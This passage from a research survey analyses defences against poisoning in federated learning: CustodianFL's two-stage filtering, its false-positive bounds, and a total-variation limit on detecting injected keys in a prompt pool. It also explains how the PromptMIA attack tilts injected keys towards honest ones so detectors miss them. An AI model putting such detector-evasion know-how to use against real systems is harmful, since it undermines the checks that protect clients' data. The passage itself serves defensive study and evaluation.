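When clients trained for several steps per round in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, average accuracy across the defences without an attack was 98.5% on IID handwritten digits and 91.4% on non-IID ones. Non-IID data lower accuracy even without a defence, but plain averaging lost only about one point between the two settings under data-poisoning attacks, so the defences probably caused much of the drop. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that these digits are an easy test that can make methods look more general than they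 are. The drop may be larger on harder images.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) also found that defences based on clients' updates flagged legitimate updates as malicious on non-IID data, which lowered accuracy. Its alternative, remote attestation, requires a client's device to prove that it is running the approved software. This avoids penalising unusual data but only works on devices that support it.

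*FL-CLEANER* (2025) is one counterexample. It reports almost no false positives on non-IID data while blocking attacks that try to ruin the model, but a weaker effect on backdoors. Its method clusters clients by errors in their models' activation maps, which are the models' internal responses to an input. A key has no activation map, so the method does not transfer directly to a prompt pool.

### Checking for an attack before filtering

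If most rounds are free of attacks, a defence can avoid many false flags by doing nothing until it sees signs of trouble. CustodianFL, the system of Han and colleagues, works in two stages:

1. The server compares each client's model with the previous global model and with that client's own earlier model. If any cosine similarity is below a threshold γ, it starts the second stage. Otherwise, it accepts all the models.
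2. The server measures each model's distance from the previous global model. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances and removes every model whose distance exceeds μ + λσ.

With γ = 0.5, the first stage succeeded at least 93% of the time in every test. Four of the ten clients were malicious in that experiment, so the result gives little evidence of how often an honest but unusual client triggers the first stage. In other tests, where attacks occurred in only some rounds, final accuracy stayed close to that of an attack-free federation.

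Han and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed distances, the chance of removing an honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

The bound on the chance of removing an honest client is 0.15% at λ = 3, the "three sigma" rule. But λ = 0.5 worked best in the paper's experiments, and there the bound is 70% and the exact chance is 31%. At that setting, if the second stage starts in a round without attackers, it would remove about three in ten honest clients.

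The cut-off must be this low because the attackers inflate the mean and standard deviation. If four of ten clients have the same large distance, they are at most 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, however far away they are, so a three-sigma rule would always miss them.

In a pool of 20 keys, four injected keys with equal scores can be at most √(16 × 19 / (20 × 4)), or 1.95, standard deviations above the pool's mean. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag about 2.6% of honest keys if honest scores are normally distributed. That is ten times the rate that would limit false alarms to 5% of clean pools. A client should therefore set its threshold using other, clean pools, not the pool it is testing.

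Requiring two stages to flag a pool before raising an alarm can make alarms much more reliable if the stages' errors are independent. Suppose the first stage flags 20% of clean pools, the second flags 5%, and each detects 90% of attacks. Together they raise false alarms in 1% of clean pools and detect 81% of attacks. With one attack per 100 pools, 45% of alarms are genuine. But the errors may not be independent, because a hospital with rare data could set off the first stage and then be removed by the second.

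A client facing a dishonest server could compare the pool with an earlier one in the first stage and apply the mutual-similarity test in the second. The client would have to compare each key separately. If the server replaces four of 20 equally long keys with perpendicular ones of the same length, the pool as a whole still has a similarity of 0.8 to the old one, well above CustodianFL's threshold.

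### The limit for a single key

Some injected keys are too similar to honest ones for any threshold to separate them. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of honest and injected keys measures how much they differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

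Any test on a single key amounts to a set A of keys that it flags. Its false-flag rate is the probability H(A) that an honest key lies in A, and its miss rate is 1 − I(A), where I(A) is the same probability for an injected key. The two add up to

H(A) + 1 − I(A) = 1 − [I(A) − H(A)] ≥ 1 − TV

No detector can beat this limit. At a distance of 0.3, for example, a test that flags 5% of honest keys must miss at least 65% of injected ones. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the distance between the scores is 0.68, and a threshold of 1 gives the smallest possible sum of the false-flag and miss rates, 0.32.

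The published attack seems quite detectable by this measure. Isolation Forest missed essentially no injected keys and flagged about 30% of honest ones, which implies a distance of at least 0.70. Because the algorithm scores each key against the rest of the pool, this figure applies to keys considered together with their pool, not to keys alone.

A test that uses more information has a different limit. Four keys could each look exactly like an honest key, with a distance of 0, and still be suspiciously similar to one another. Comparing them with an earlier pool, or counting how many inputs select them, could also reveal a difference that their positions do not.

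### The attacker's trade between concealment and accuracy

An attacker can reduce the distance with PromptMIA's optional tilt towards honest keys, which Nguyen and colleagues control with a setting β between 0 and 1. To build an injected key, the server mixes a random direction r with the direction b of a randomly chosen honest key:

f = (1 − β) · r + β · b

It then removes the part of f that points towards the target query and combines the rest with the query, so that the key keeps its chosen similarity to the target. At β = 0, the honest key has no effect. In tests on CIFAR-100, the injected keys moved closer to honest ones as β rose, and the attack's success rate fell.

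The geometry explains why. Suppose that r, b and the target query are all at right angles and the key has a similarity of 0.6 to the target. Its similarity to the honest key it imitates is then

0.8 · β / √((1 − β)² + β²)

This gives 0.44 at β = 0.4, 0.67 at β = 0.6 and 0.78 at β = 0.8. From about β = 0.53, the injected key is closer to the honest key than to its own target, so it is also close to inputs that belong to the honest key. If the other honest keys are far away, the injected key is among the four selected for these inputs, and its prompt changes whether or not the client has the target. If several honest keys serve the same inputs, the injected key has to be closer before this happens.

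Like imitation, spreading the injected keys over a wider range of similarities to the target lowered the server's success rate.

A detector can miss every key at β = 0.8 and still defeat the attack, provided the server's guesses at that value are no better than chance. To check whether a detector defeats the attack, a defender would have to measure the server's remaining advantage at each value of β, with the detector running and the server free to choose how many changed prompts it requires. The highest advantage measured is the risk that clients face.
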